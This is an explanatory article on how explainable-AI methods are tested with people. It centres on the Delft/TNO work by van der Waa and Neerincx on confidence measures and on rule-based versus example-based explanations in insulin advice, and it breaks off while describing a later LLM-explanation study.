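# Mark Neerincx and the evaluation of explainable AI with users

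## Why AI explanations are tested with people, and what a sound test requires

Mark Neerincx is professor of human-centred computing at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and principal scientist at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Both posts concern how people and AI systems work together. In the lecture slides *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of Human-Agent Partnerships*, he says the Delft group's mission is to "understand and engineer human-agent collaboration", with methods from computer science, psychology and design. His TNO staff page, *Mark Neerincx*, describes work on AI partners for healthcare, security and defence teams.

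Part of this work examines whether AI systems' explanations are useful to the people who receive them. Jasper van der Waa, also of TNO and Delft, is first author of the two main studies, and Neerincx is last of the four authors on both, so it is safer to attribute the designs and findings to the groups than to Neerincx personally. *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems* (van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score for how likely a piece of advice is to be correct. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared two styles of explanation for insulin advice.

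A decision support system is software that advises a person who makes the final decision. Explainable AI (XAI) covers the methods by which an AI system gives people reasons for its output, or information about it. When a route planner recommends the ring road, a driver who asks "why?" usually has an alternative in mind, such as the road through the centre, and wants to know why the planner did not pick it. A contrastive explanation answers this narrower question of why the system gave one piece of advice rather than another. It can skip everything the two routes have in common, which keeps it short.

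The planner could explain its advice with a rule: "If you had left before seven, I would have sent you through the centre." This rule-based explanation states the threshold that separates the given advice from the alternative. An example-based explanation would instead cite similar trips, such as one last Tuesday at eight, when the ring road was faster, and one early on Sunday, when the centre was. Although both explanations sound helpful, a driver may misread them, forget them by the next trip, or take them as a reason to obey the planner when it is wrong.

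*Using Perceptual and Cognitive Explanations for Enhanced Human-Agent Team Performance* (Neerincx, van der Waa and colleagues, 2018) presents a perceptual-cognitive explanation framework (PeCoX) that separates generating an explanation from communicating it and from receiving it. At the perceptual level, the system estimates how confident it can be in its output and works out which alternative the user has in mind. At the cognitive level, it selects which of the agent's "beliefs", "goals" and "emotions" to mention. The group reported early positive effects on people's understanding, and also a need to fit explanations to the situation and to how much information a person can process. A programmer can check how an explanation is generated without involving users, but testing how it is received requires people, because a driver who is busy merging may not take in a correct, clearly displayed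 explanation.

### How often researchers test explanations on users

Van der Waa and colleagues justified their 2021 study with two literature surveys, both now dated. Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed 62 papers, of which 97% said that explanations serve a user need and 41% did not test their explanations with users. Of the papers that did run a test, 27% discussed its context well, 19% its results and 14% its limitations. Adadi and colleagues reviewed 381 papers and found that 5% focused explicitly on evaluation. The two surveys do not conflict, because focusing explicitly on evaluation is a stricter criterion than including a user test. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still cites the 5% figure.

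In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 XAI papers and found that 128 of them (0.7%) included a test with people. They used a keyword filter to find 253 papers whose title or abstract mentioned human testing, read these, dropped 16 as off topic, and scored the remaining 237. The result is almost certainly too low because the filter looked for "user" or "human" just before words such as "experiment", "trial" or "interview", but not "study". It therefore missed abstracts that mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to just 7%.

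Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give a better guide to current machine-learning research in *Position*. They had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 11% included user studies, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation matches what the model does, and 77% proposed a new method. The language model agreed with human readers on 88% of a check sample of only 25 answers. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so the 11% describes the people who build explanation methods rather than everyone who studies them.

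Testing with people is somewhat more common in medicine. The review *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that 18 of 62 studies reported validation through physician feedback. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, about a quarter of the reviewed studies (16) had clinicians or other readers assess cases or outputs in a structured way.

However, the number of tests doesn't show how good they are. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues credited with a human test, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many of the tests were almost uninformative because they asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether the output was explainable, or compared the new method with a baseline that had obvious errors.

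### What makes a user test sound

Van der Waa and colleagues judge user tests by two standards from the social sciences, construct validity and reliability. A construct is what a study sets out to measure, such as understanding or trust, and construct validity is how accurately the study measures that rather than something related. Reliability is how consistent the results are, both between parts of the test and when another team repeats it. A test can meet one standard without the other. For example, drivers may give the same rating to "I understand this route planner" every week, but the rating may reflect how tidy the screen looks rather than how well they understand the planner.

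A user study is less valid when its constructs are vague or its measures arbitrary, and less reliable when it is thinly documented, uses an unsuitable task or relies on noisy measures. The group offers three sets of recommendations to address these problems. They restate what cognitive psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers already know, for XAI researchers who have little experience with user studies, and the group does not present them as new.

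**Constructs and theory.** Researchers should define their constructs and then draw a causal diagram, with arrows for the effects they expect one construct to have on another. In the group's own diagram, system understanding (a user's ability to know how the system behaves in a new situation, and why) is expected to raise task performance (how often the person, aided by the system, decides correctly). Persuasive power (how far an explanation makes users follow advice, whether or not it is correct) is expected to lower performance when the system sometimes errs. A team that left out persuasive power could see users follow more advice and mistake this for a gain in understanding. The group found trust too hard to define, so it measured related constructs instead of measuring trust directly.

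It also recommends drawing on philosophy for definitions, and on psychology and human-computer interaction for theories of how people and computers explain things. These recommendations guard against results that nobody else can interpret or repeat. Following them also means that a failed hypothesis counts against a stated theory.

**Use case, participants and setting.** The choice of task determines who can take part, what they know and how widely the results apply. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest placing a study on a scale proposed by Doshi-Velez and Kim, which runs from real tasks with domain experts ("application-grounded"), through simplified tasks with lay people ("human-grounded"), to tests with no people at all ("functionally-grounded"). A simplified task gives the researcher more control, but its results are not equivalent to those from a real setting such as a hospital ward.

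Participants' prior knowledge and misconceptions can also outweigh the effect of an explanation, so the group recruited healthy people rather than diabetes patients for its insulin experiments. Online platforms provide plenty of participants, but the quality of the data is doubtful, so the group prefers a controlled room without distractions.

The drawback of this control is that participants are often not the system's intended users. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) reviewed 73 papers with 77 user studies, and in 43% of the studies the participants were lay people for whom the system was not intended. Those studies averaged 165 participants, against 24 for studies with expert users. Researchers usually have to choose between testing the intended users and testing a large number of people. Which matters more depends on the claim being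 tested. Healthy volunteers can help to compare styles of explanation in general, but testing an insulin adviser on them cannot show that it is fit for patients.

Self-reported measures record what participants say about their own understanding, trust or performance, while behavioural measures record what they do, such as whether they can predict the system's next piece of advice. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend using both, because people can be wrong about what they understand, and a behavioural measure often captures only one aspect of behaviour.

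They also recommend measuring implicitly, without telling participants that the explanations are being tested. Participants who know may study the explanations harder than real users would, which would inflate the measured benefit. Researchers also need to check for bias, which can come from participants with firm views about AI or from giving one explanation a more attractive layout than the other. Pilot studies and expert reviews can catch an uneven layout early, and a usability questionnaire can show whether one version was simply easier to read.

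### Later guidance and the problem of comparison

Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) report in *Explainability in Focus* on a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where XAI researchers settled on the same combination of self-reported and behavioural measures. They add that using both reveals the gap between what users believe they understand and what they do understand, which matters because overconfident users may rely on a system too much and underconfident ones too little.

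They also separate trust from reliance. Reliance is behaviour that researchers can observe, whereas trust is a relation between a person and a system and, according to the report, has no distinct measure. One way to measure reliance is to let people decide first, then show them the system's advice and count how often they switch. This isolates reliance better than counting how often people follow advice, which includes every case where they would have made the same choice anyway.

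Stumpf and colleagues go further than the 2021 recommendations by tying the choice of measures to how the explanation will be used. An auditor checking a system for unfairness needs actual understanding and explanations that accurately reflect the model, while the joint performance of human and AI hardly matters. For a developer who wants to improve the model, performance matters most.

Even well-designed studies may be hard to compare with one another. Kim and colleagues found 30 properties being tested in their sample of 73 papers, and only 19 papers used an evaluation framework that another paper in the sample also used. Four studies based their measures of satisfaction with explanations on the same published scale, but three changed the number of questions and the rating scale, and the fourth did not report which questions or ratings it used.

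The 2021 recommendations only partly address this. If every team defines "understanding" carefully but differently, each study becomes easier to judge, but the results still can't be combined. Borrowing existing theory, as the recommendations advise, should help, but shared questionnaires and tasks would probably help more.

### The case for testing without users

Kim and colleagues found no consensus that user tests are necessary. Computational tests are cheaper and faster, and they can run thousands of times. Nauta and colleagues, whose 2023 review Kim and colleagues discuss, want developers to optimise a model for accuracy and interpretability at once during training. This requires a score that a computer can calculate, because developers cannot run a user study at every training step.

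A stronger argument is that users cannot see whether an explanation is true. An explanation may misrepresent the model and still seem clear and trustworthy, and it would then score well in a study that asked only for users' opinions. Stumpf and colleagues therefore want two technical checks before any user study: fidelity, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's decision process, and stability, which is whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Van der Waa and colleagues mention fidelity only as something that computational experiments measure. The Dagstuhl order, with technical checks first, seems right, at least for explanations that software generates.

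Other objections are weaker. Suh and colleagues answer the complaint that human participants are biased and hard to sample by arguing that the same is true of the standard datasets AI researchers still use to measure accuracy. Their reply shows that the complaint applies a double standard, but it doesn't excuse a badly sampled study. Explanations that are short or in plain language also need testing, though some developers say they don't, because such texts often confuse people. Suh and colleagues make one exception, for work that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries, because experts can check the discovered principle directly.

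Much of the dispute is about whether a better computational score means better understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 participants. Each participant saw a series of curves with one region highlighted and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each curve A or B. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. The researchers had built the AI's rule themselves, so they could set exactly how much the highlight overlapped with the region that decided the label. The overlap was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, with a separate group for each level.

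Participants predicted worse when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, and mostly stayed near chance. But the 55% group did no worse than the 70% group, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, and many of the others stayed near chance. The task was artificial, with one explanation format and no group that went without explanations, so the exact levels will not carry over to other systems. Still, the results are consistent with using computational scores to screen out bad explanations and user tests to find out whether the remaining ones help people.

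Self-reports would have been a poor substitute for the prediction task. Across the four groups, they correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.24 at most), and 37% of the people with the worst explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked. But the prediction task was also an imperfect measure of understanding. Of the 23 people who predicted successfully with perfect explanations, only 12 could name the feature that the AI used, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern.

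## Confidence scores that users can follow: technical tests, interviews and a survey

A user who knows why a system gave its advice may still not know how likely the advice is to be correct. The 2020 study addresses this problem. Its main use case is keeping a ship in position at sea, for example while it is connected to an oil rig. An autopilot controls the thrusters, and a decision support system warns a human operator when it predicts that the ship will drift. If the system misses a drift while the operator is away from the controls, the ship can break its connection to the rig and spill oil. The operator therefore needs to know how far to trust each prediction. Knowing the system's overall accuracy isn't enough, because a system that is usually right can still be unreliable in some conditions, such as an unusual combination of wind and current.

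Van der Waa and colleagues want a confidence measure to have four properties. It should be accurate, with high scores for correct advice and low scores for incorrect advice. It should be predictable, rising steadily with evidence for the advice and falling with evidence against it. It should be transparent, so that users can understand the algorithm, and explainable, so that the system can give reasons for any single score.

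The group judges that none of the usual measures has all four properties. SoftMax, the final step in many neural networks, turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. The group rates it as accurate but not predictable, transparent or explainable, partly because a tiny change in the input can make the score jump. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities, is more predictable, but users cannot easily see where its numbers come from.

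### From past cases to a score

The group's alternative, the interpretable confidence measure (ICM), scores a piece of advice by looking at similar past cases. It first appeared, as the "intuitive certainty measure", in a 2018 conference paper, *ICM*, by van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues. It treats the system as a black box, so it can be added to any model whose advice people can later check. The 2020 version has four steps:

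1. **Update.** ICM keeps a memory of past cases, each with the answer that proved correct. In the simplest version, each new case replaces the oldest one, so the memory keeps up with changing conditions.
2. **Select.** It picks the past cases most similar to the current one, such as the eight with the closest wind, current and wave readings.
3. **Separate.** It divides them into supporting cases, where the current advice would have been correct, and opposing cases, where some other advice would have been.
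4. **Compute.** It gives each case a weight, adds up the supporting weights ($W_+$) and the opposing weights ($W_-$), and calculates

$$C = \frac{W_+ - W_-}{W_+ + W_-}$$

The score runs from −1, when every selected case contradicts the advice, to +1, when every case supports it. Suppose the system predicts that the ship will stay in place, and the ship did so in six of the eight most similar past cases. If all eight cases have equal weight, the score is (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5.

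Equal weights don't reflect how similar each case is to the current one. A Gaussian weight, $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, shrinks quickly as the distance $d$ from the current case grows, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly. With $\sigma = 1$, a case at distance 1 has a weight of about 0.61 and a case at distance 2 about 0.14. If two supporting cases lie at distances 1 and 2 and one opposing case lies at distance 1, the two cases at distance 1 cancel out. The score is 0.14 / 1.35, or about 0.10. The 2018 paper used the supporting share of the total weight, which ranges from 0 to 1. On that scale, the same cases score 0.55.

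The older scale is probably easier to read. On the newer one, a score of 0.5 means that 75% of the evidence supports the advice, but the group suggests that the system tell users it is "0.5 confident", which many people would take to mean a 50% chance that the advice is right.

The 2018 paper describes the measure as "based on errors it made in the past", where "it" is the model being judged. This is slightly misleading, because the formula uses the correct answers from past cases, not the model's advice at the time. ICM is therefore closer to a second opinion from a simpler model than to a record of the first model's mistakes.

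The number of cases also affects the score. With two equally weighted cases, the score can only be −1, 0 or +1, so it jumps. Selecting more cases smooths it, but selecting too many brings in cases that have little to do with the current one. In the group's example, the scores then moved towards zero. ICM's similarity measure involves a similar trade-off. Users can understand a simple distance between sensor readings, but it may work badly for images. A neural network could learn a better measure for images, but users would find it harder to follow.

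### How accurate the scores were

The group tested ICM on two standard datasets, one for diagnosing heart failure and one for recognising handwritten digits. Three types of model classified the data, each with its own confidence measure: a support vector machine with Platt scaling, a random forest with the share of votes among its decision trees, and a small neural network with SoftMax. ICM did about as well as all three measures. The group counted an ICM score as accurate if it was zero or higher for a correct classification, or negative for an incorrect one.

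The competing measures have no negative values, so the group adjusted the rule for them and counted a confidence of zero as accurate when the classification was wrong. Taken literally, this rule puts these measures at a serious disadvantage, because the answer a model picks always has some probability or at least one vote, so its confidence would never be zero. The measures would count as accurate for every correct classification and for no wrong ones, so their score would equal the model's own accuracy.

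Matching that is easy. The models classified 97% to 99% of the test digits correctly, so a measure that always displayed full confidence would also have scored 97% to 99%.

The ship result has the same problem. The 2020 article cites an earlier study in which ICM was 87% accurate at judging a deep neural network's drift predictions. For the 2018 paper, the group trained a network on simulated data for the same kind of task, predicting whether a ship would drift less than 5 metres, 5 to 10 metres or more than 10 metres in the next 15 minutes. That network was right 96.59% of the time. If the network behind the 87% figure was about as good, always reporting full confidence would have been more accurate than using ICM, though useless to an operator because it would never flag an error. An operator would need to know how many errors ICM flagged and how many correct predictions it cast doubt on,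 and neither can be worked out from the 87% figure.

The tests of ICM's practicality are more convincing. On the heart and digits data, it needed to store only about 10% as many cases as the models were trained on. In another test, the group abruptly changed the pattern in some artificial data after 100 cases. ICM adapted almost as well as a random forest retrained after every new case, although it needs someone to keep supplying the correct answers.

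### What the ship operators understood and preferred

Whether a measure is transparent depends on the people using it. *The design and validation of an intuitive confidence measure* (Van der Waa, van Diggelen and Neerincx, 2018) reports interviews with five maritime professionals who were potential users and knew nothing about machine learning. They first worked through simulated situations in which an assistant made predictions with confidence values. They then compared ICM with SoftMax and a method by Park and colleagues, in which a second model learns to predict whether the first one is right.

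For each measure, participants read a description, saw examples, rated their own understanding and explained the measure in their own words. The interviewer and a machine-learning expert also rated the participants' understanding. Both raters gave ICM the highest ratings on average, although one participant could not follow its written description. All five participants thought they had at least a basic grasp of the other two measures, but the raters disagreed.

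Even so, three of the five leaned towards Park's method. Nearly all of them had misread it as a combination of ICM and a probability, so their preference was partly based on a misunderstanding. When they explained a confidence value themselves, their reasoning was similar to how ICM works. Two participants saw no use for a confidence score because they thought a system should either be right or give no prediction.

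The 2020 article appears to describe the same interviews, but the details differ. It lists the other methods as Platt scaling and SoftMax, and reports that participants preferred SoftMax, the network's own output. In the workshop paper, they preferred Park's second model. Loose naming may explain some of the differences, since Park's method and Platt scaling both fit a logistic curve to a model's outputs, but it doesn't explain the conflict over which method participants preferred. The 2020 article refers readers to the first ICM paper for details, but that paper contains no user test. The workshop paper is probably the safer source because it was written sooner after the interviews and gives each participant's ratings.

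Both accounts say that participants understood ICM best but tended to prefer something more complex. According to the 2020 article, the operators find it hard to estimate confidence in their own work, so they expected a good measure to be complicated. Some thought ICM was too simple to be accurate, which was not unreasonable given the 87%. Yet when they saw explanations of individual predictions, they preferred ICM's on average, because these referred to past examples. The group concludes that users may prefer complexity even when they need transparency.

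The five interviews show that experts can misread a confidence measure and still like it, but they are too few to show how common this is. The ratings of understanding could also be biased, because the workshop paper does not mention any attempt to hide from the raters which measure was the group's own.

### The self-driving car survey

The group then surveyed a larger sample of 40 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks. It asked them to imagine that they had spent several years driving a car that could advise them to turn its self-driving mode on or off and could display its confidence in that advice. They rated how important three kinds of information would be in deciding whether to follow the advice, on a scale from 1 to 7.

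All three ratings were high. Participants rated both their past experience with the car's advice (Z = 3.71, p < 0.001) and predictions about future conditions, such as the weather (Z = 2.89, p = 0.004), as more important than understanding the algorithm. The ratings for past experience and future conditions did not differ significantly (Z = 1.58, p = 0.115). These results support ICM's use of past cases more than the emphasis on a transparent algorithm.

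They also ranked five versions of the advice. A general summary of past experience ranked higher than the same summary with a specific case in which the advice had proved wrong (Z = 3.34, p = 0.001). It also ranked higher than predictions about future conditions (Z = 2.35, p = 0.019) and advice with no further information (Z = 4.39, p < 0.001), but not higher than a description of the current situation. The group reports no correction for the ten comparisons. With a strict correction, the result for future conditions would no longer be significant, but the other two would be.

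Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that participants disliked the specific case because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. They argue that a system should show such failures anyway, since users need them to judge when to trust it. That advice seems sound, but the survey can't establish why participants disliked the specific case. The version with the failure was also longer, and no version described a specific success, so participants may have found that one anecdote added little to a summary. In their conclusion, the researchers also claim that participants especially liked explanations that highlighted specific experiences. This is hard to reconcile with the ranking, in which the specific case scored significantly better than only the version with no information.

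The survey measured what people expected to want from a car they had never driven. The group later recommended combining self-reports with behavioural measures, but the survey collected only self-reports. In neither the interviews nor the survey did the group compare decisions people made with and without ICM, and the 2020 article acknowledges that effects on task performance still need testing.

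### Whether showing confidence improves decisions

Other researchers have since come closer to such a test, though not with ICM itself. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) cite ICM and address a question it left open, why a score is as high as it is and not lower. Their explanations showed how the score would change if, for example, a person had a different occupation. In two experiments with 180 people in total, participants picked which of three people a model would be most confident about. Those who saw explanations did better, and reported more trust in the model, than those who saw none. However, the group without explanations saw no confidence figures, so part of the advantage came from having the relevant information. The experiments did not test whether anyone made better decisions.

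Some participants also refused to apply an example to a person with a different job, even though the same trend held. ICM could have the same problem, because its explanations only work if users accept that the past cases resemble the present one.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured decisions in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, and half of those answers were wrong. People who saw no uncertainty information answered 66% of the questions correctly, and people who saw a single score for the whole answer got 62% right. The difference was not significant. The score made people slightly less sure of their own answers (4.09 against 4.25 on a five-point scale). *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) likewise found that people were less confident in their decisions when they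 were shown a forecast's uncertainty.

One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the scores were poor. The language model had estimated its own uncertainty, and such estimates are often overconfident. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment that suggests another possible reason. Participants followed high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, but their decisions were no better. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so a warning that its advice might be wrong did little to help them find a better answer.

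Good confidence scores can help a lot when people do have something to contribute. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) asked 110 people which colour of dot was most common in a short animation, then showed them an AI's answer and confidence and let them change their answers. Four versions of the AI were equally accurate (66%) but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

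| AI's accuracy | Probability that a right answer scored higher | People's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% (no better than chance) | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 78% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where a less accurate AI with informative scores helped people more than a more accurate AI with less informative scores. For ICM, testing how well the scores separate correct predictions from incorrect ones would be far more useful than testing whether the score falls on the correct side of zero.

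How confidence is displayed also matters. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) had 104 people choose replies to customer emails with the help of an AI that ranked the options. Half saw the AI's confidence as decimals and half as traffic lights. The two emails where the AI ranked the wrong reply first gave opposite results. When the top two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, both got a yellow light, and 45 of the 51 people who saw traffic lights chose correctly, compared with 35 of the 53 who saw decimals. When the scores were 0.50 and 0.24, the correct reply got a red light, and 43 of the 51 people who saw traffic lights chose correctly, compared with 51 of the 53 who saw decimals. The study had only two such emails and no group without confidence information, so it can't show which display is better in general, but it does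 show that the cut-off points between colours can mislead people.

Users may also learn to correct for a flawed score. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the answer each time. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to adapt. These participants saw the AI fail in half of the rounds, whereas a ship's operator whose system is right 96% of the time would see few failures to learn from.

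## Controlled experiments: rules and examples in insulin advice

In the 2021 study, van der Waa and colleagues measured what people did with explanations as well as what they thought of them. Volunteers imagined they had type 1 diabetes, which requires people to take insulin to control their blood sugar. Before each meal, a decision support system advised them on their insulin dose.

The group expected rules to lead to better decisions than examples. A rule tells people the threshold, so they should learn to predict the system and notice when it is likely to be wrong, though it gives them little reason to believe the advice. An example should persuade people to follow the advice because it shows that the same advice worked before, but they have to work out the threshold themselves.

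### The adviser and its explanations

Each situation listed three factors, such as hours of sleep or planned exercise, and a fictitious adviser recommended a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. Six factors could affect the dose, while three others (water intake, caffeine and mood) were distractions. The adviser used the correct thresholds in Experiment I, but three of its thresholds were slightly wrong in Experiment II.

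| Factor | Effect on dose | Correct threshold | Adviser's threshold in Experiment II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned alcohol | Lower | More than 1 unit | Same |
| Planned exercise | Lower | More than 17 minutes | More than 20 minutes |
| Physical health | Lower | Diarrhoea and nausea | Same |
| Sleep | Higher | Less than 6 hours | Same |
| Temperature | Higher | Above 26 °C | Above 31 °C |
| Expected tension | Higher | Above level 3 | Above level 4 |

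The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and revised them with XAI researchers and interaction designers, so that neither style would look better than the other. The experiments therefore tested an ideal version of each style, whereas software that generates explanations could pick an unimportant factor or an unhelpful example.

The group illustrates the two styles with a cold day on which the adviser recommends a lower dose. In the rule-based explanation, the advice would have been a normal dose "if the temperature was above 30 degrees". The example-based explanation cites the day before, when "it was 7 degrees and the same advice proved to be correct", and a day two months earlier, at 31 degrees, when a normal dose was right. As worded here, neither explanation shows what the adviser would recommend at 20 degrees.

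Each experiment had 45 participants, split equally into three groups that saw rules, examples or no explanation. Nobody took part in both. The researchers wanted people with no close experience of diabetes, but 16 participants turned out to have a friend or relative with the condition. The researchers kept them because they knew no more about diabetes than the others did. Everyone completed 18 learning trials and then 30 test trials.

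### Experiment I: understanding the adviser

In the learning trials, participants read a situation and the advice, and two of the groups also read an explanation. Participants then chose a dose. They did not find out whether they had chosen correctly, and nobody told them to study the explanations. In the test trials, they read new situations without advice. They predicted what the adviser would recommend and picked the factor they thought had decided it.

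People who had seen rules named the decisive factor correctly more often than people who had seen examples or no explanation. The overall difference between the three groups was significant (F = 14.816, p < 0.001, where F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them). People who had seen examples did not do significantly better than those who had seen no explanation (p = .796). The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the advice (p = .264).

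Naming the factor that mattered is the easier part of understanding. Each rule pointed to that factor, so participants could do well by remembering which factors had come up. The examples did so less directly, because participants had to compare two past days to see what had changed. Only participants in the examples groups complained that the information wasn't concise or well arranged, so its layout may explain part of the difference between rules and examples.

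After the test, participants rated their own understanding. Those who had seen rules gave higher ratings than those who had seen no explanation (p = .001). The group also writes that participants who had seen rules felt they understood the adviser better than those who had seen examples, but that difference was not significant (p = .072).

The ratings did not correlate significantly with how well people predicted the advice (r = −.007) or how often they named the right factor (r = .192). With 45 people, an observed correlation of .192 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the experiment can't rule out a relationship between the ratings and understanding. The much larger experiment by Baer and colleagues makes a weak relationship more believable. Rules made people feel that they understood the adviser but did not measurably improve their predictions of its advice.

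### Experiment II: following the advice

The adviser in the second experiment had three wrong thresholds, so it was right 66.7% of the time. Participants found out after each of the 18 learning trials whether their dose was correct, so they could see that the adviser made mistakes. In the 30 test trials, they again saw the advice and any explanation before choosing a dose, and the researchers counted how often they followed the advice and chose correctly.

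Both styles made people follow the advice more often than no explanation did (p = .049 for rules, p < .001 for examples). The difference between rules and examples was not significant (p = .068), so the experiment did not confirm that examples are more persuasive.

The result for rules is fragile. One participant who had seen rules followed the advice only a third of the time, and the group excluded this person as a statistical outlier. The group reports that the exclusion changed the results, but doesn't give the results with this person included. The difference between rules and no explanation was only just significant after the exclusion, so it may well not have been significant before. The exclusion is also debatable because the experiment measured how often people follow advice, and this person was excluded for rejecting most of it.

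Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .192), although it was highest among people who saw examples. Participants also rated how well they could tell right advice from wrong. Their ratings did not differ significantly between groups (p = .069) or correlate significantly with how many correct decisions they made (r = .146).

### What happens when people follow more advice

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations made people follow advice more often "even when incorrect". They did not report results for correct and incorrect advice separately, so readers have to work out from the totals whether people followed incorrect advice more often.

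There were only two possible doses, so anyone who rejected wrong advice automatically chose the correct one. Following one more piece of right advice therefore adds a correct decision, and following one more piece of wrong advice removes one. If explanations lead someone to follow $R$ more pieces of right advice and $W$ more pieces of wrong advice, then

$$\text{change in advice followed} = R + W$$

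$$\text{change in correct decisions} = R - W$$

If people follow more advice and make the same number of correct decisions, $R$ and $W$ must be equal. Suppose a participant follows six more pieces of advice in the 30 test trials:

| Extra right advice followed | Extra wrong advice followed | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | +6 |
| 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

If 20 of the 30 pieces of advice are right and 10 are wrong, the equal numbers in the last row represent different increases in rate, 15 percentage points for following right advice and 30 for following wrong advice.

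The group's conclusion is probably correct, because it describes the gains in accuracy as small. But a non-significant difference does not prove that accuracy stayed the same. If accuracy rose a little, more of the extra advice people followed was right than wrong, as in the middle row.

It is also unclear whether following more advice was a mistake. The adviser was right 66.7% of the time, and the group says that following it more often than that shows "an adverse amount of persuasion". But someone who can't tell right advice from wrong does best by always following it, which gives 66.7% correct decisions. Following a random two-thirds of the advice would give only 56%. Persuasion does harm when it leads people to drop objections that are right more than half the time.

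Participants had little chance to learn when to object. The adviser's mistakes came from three thresholds that were slightly off, so it would be wrong at 28 °C, for example, but right at 20 °C or 35 °C. The learning trials included six mistakes, or about two per threshold if they were evenly spread. Afterwards, participants estimated on average that the adviser was right 74.8% of the time, almost the same as the 75.2% average in Experiment I, where it was always right but nobody received feedback.

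### Why the explanations did not help more

The group believes the main reason is that the explanations lacked a causal rationale. The explanations gave the amount of exercise at which the advice changed, but not why exercise affects the dose. This idea came from informal conversations after the experiments. Participants said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know the reasons behind the rules.

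The hypothesis is reasonable, but the group did not test it, which would have required another set of participants who received causal explanations. It also fits Experiment I better than Experiment II. Knowing why exercise lowers the need for insulin could help someone remember whether the advice is to take more or less, but it would not help them work out that the adviser's cut-off should be 17 minutes instead of 20.

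A simpler possible reason, which the group acknowledges, is that many of the situations were too easy. People with no explanation named nearly 70% of the decisive factors, compared with the 33% they would get by guessing, so explanations had less room to help. The learning trials may also have been too few for people to work out thresholds from examples.

The experiments were also small. A study with three groups of 15 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect's size, f, is at least about 0.48, where f measures how far apart the group averages are relative to the variation within groups. By convention, 0.4 is already large. If the three averages are evenly spaced, an f of 0.48 means that the best and worst groups differ by about 1.2 standard deviations. The accuracy differences in Experiment II correspond to an f of about 0.29, and an experiment this small would miss a true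 effect of that size more often than not.

According to the article's abstract, neither style improves task performance. The results support a weaker claim, that neither style produced an improvement large enough to detect in a study of 45 people.

### Whether later studies found better decisions

Larger bodies of evidence suggest that any improvement is usually small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments in which 7,706 participants chose between options. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations over AI advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of 0.9 points. A two-group experiment would need roughly 1,900 people per group to detect an effect of this size reliably.

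Even this estimate may be too high. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not significant, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. Example-based explanations had an estimated effect of 0.07, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.27, and Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Compared with no help, AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations.

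In the introduction to the meta-analysis, Haag cites the insulin study as an example of explanations improving performance, although the improvement was not significant. The meta-analysis excludes studies in which people predicted an AI's output, so it is relevant to Experiment II but not Experiment I.

The closest recent parallel to Experiment II used explanations written by a language model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people answer 20 two-option questions about either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which was correct about 67% to 76% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

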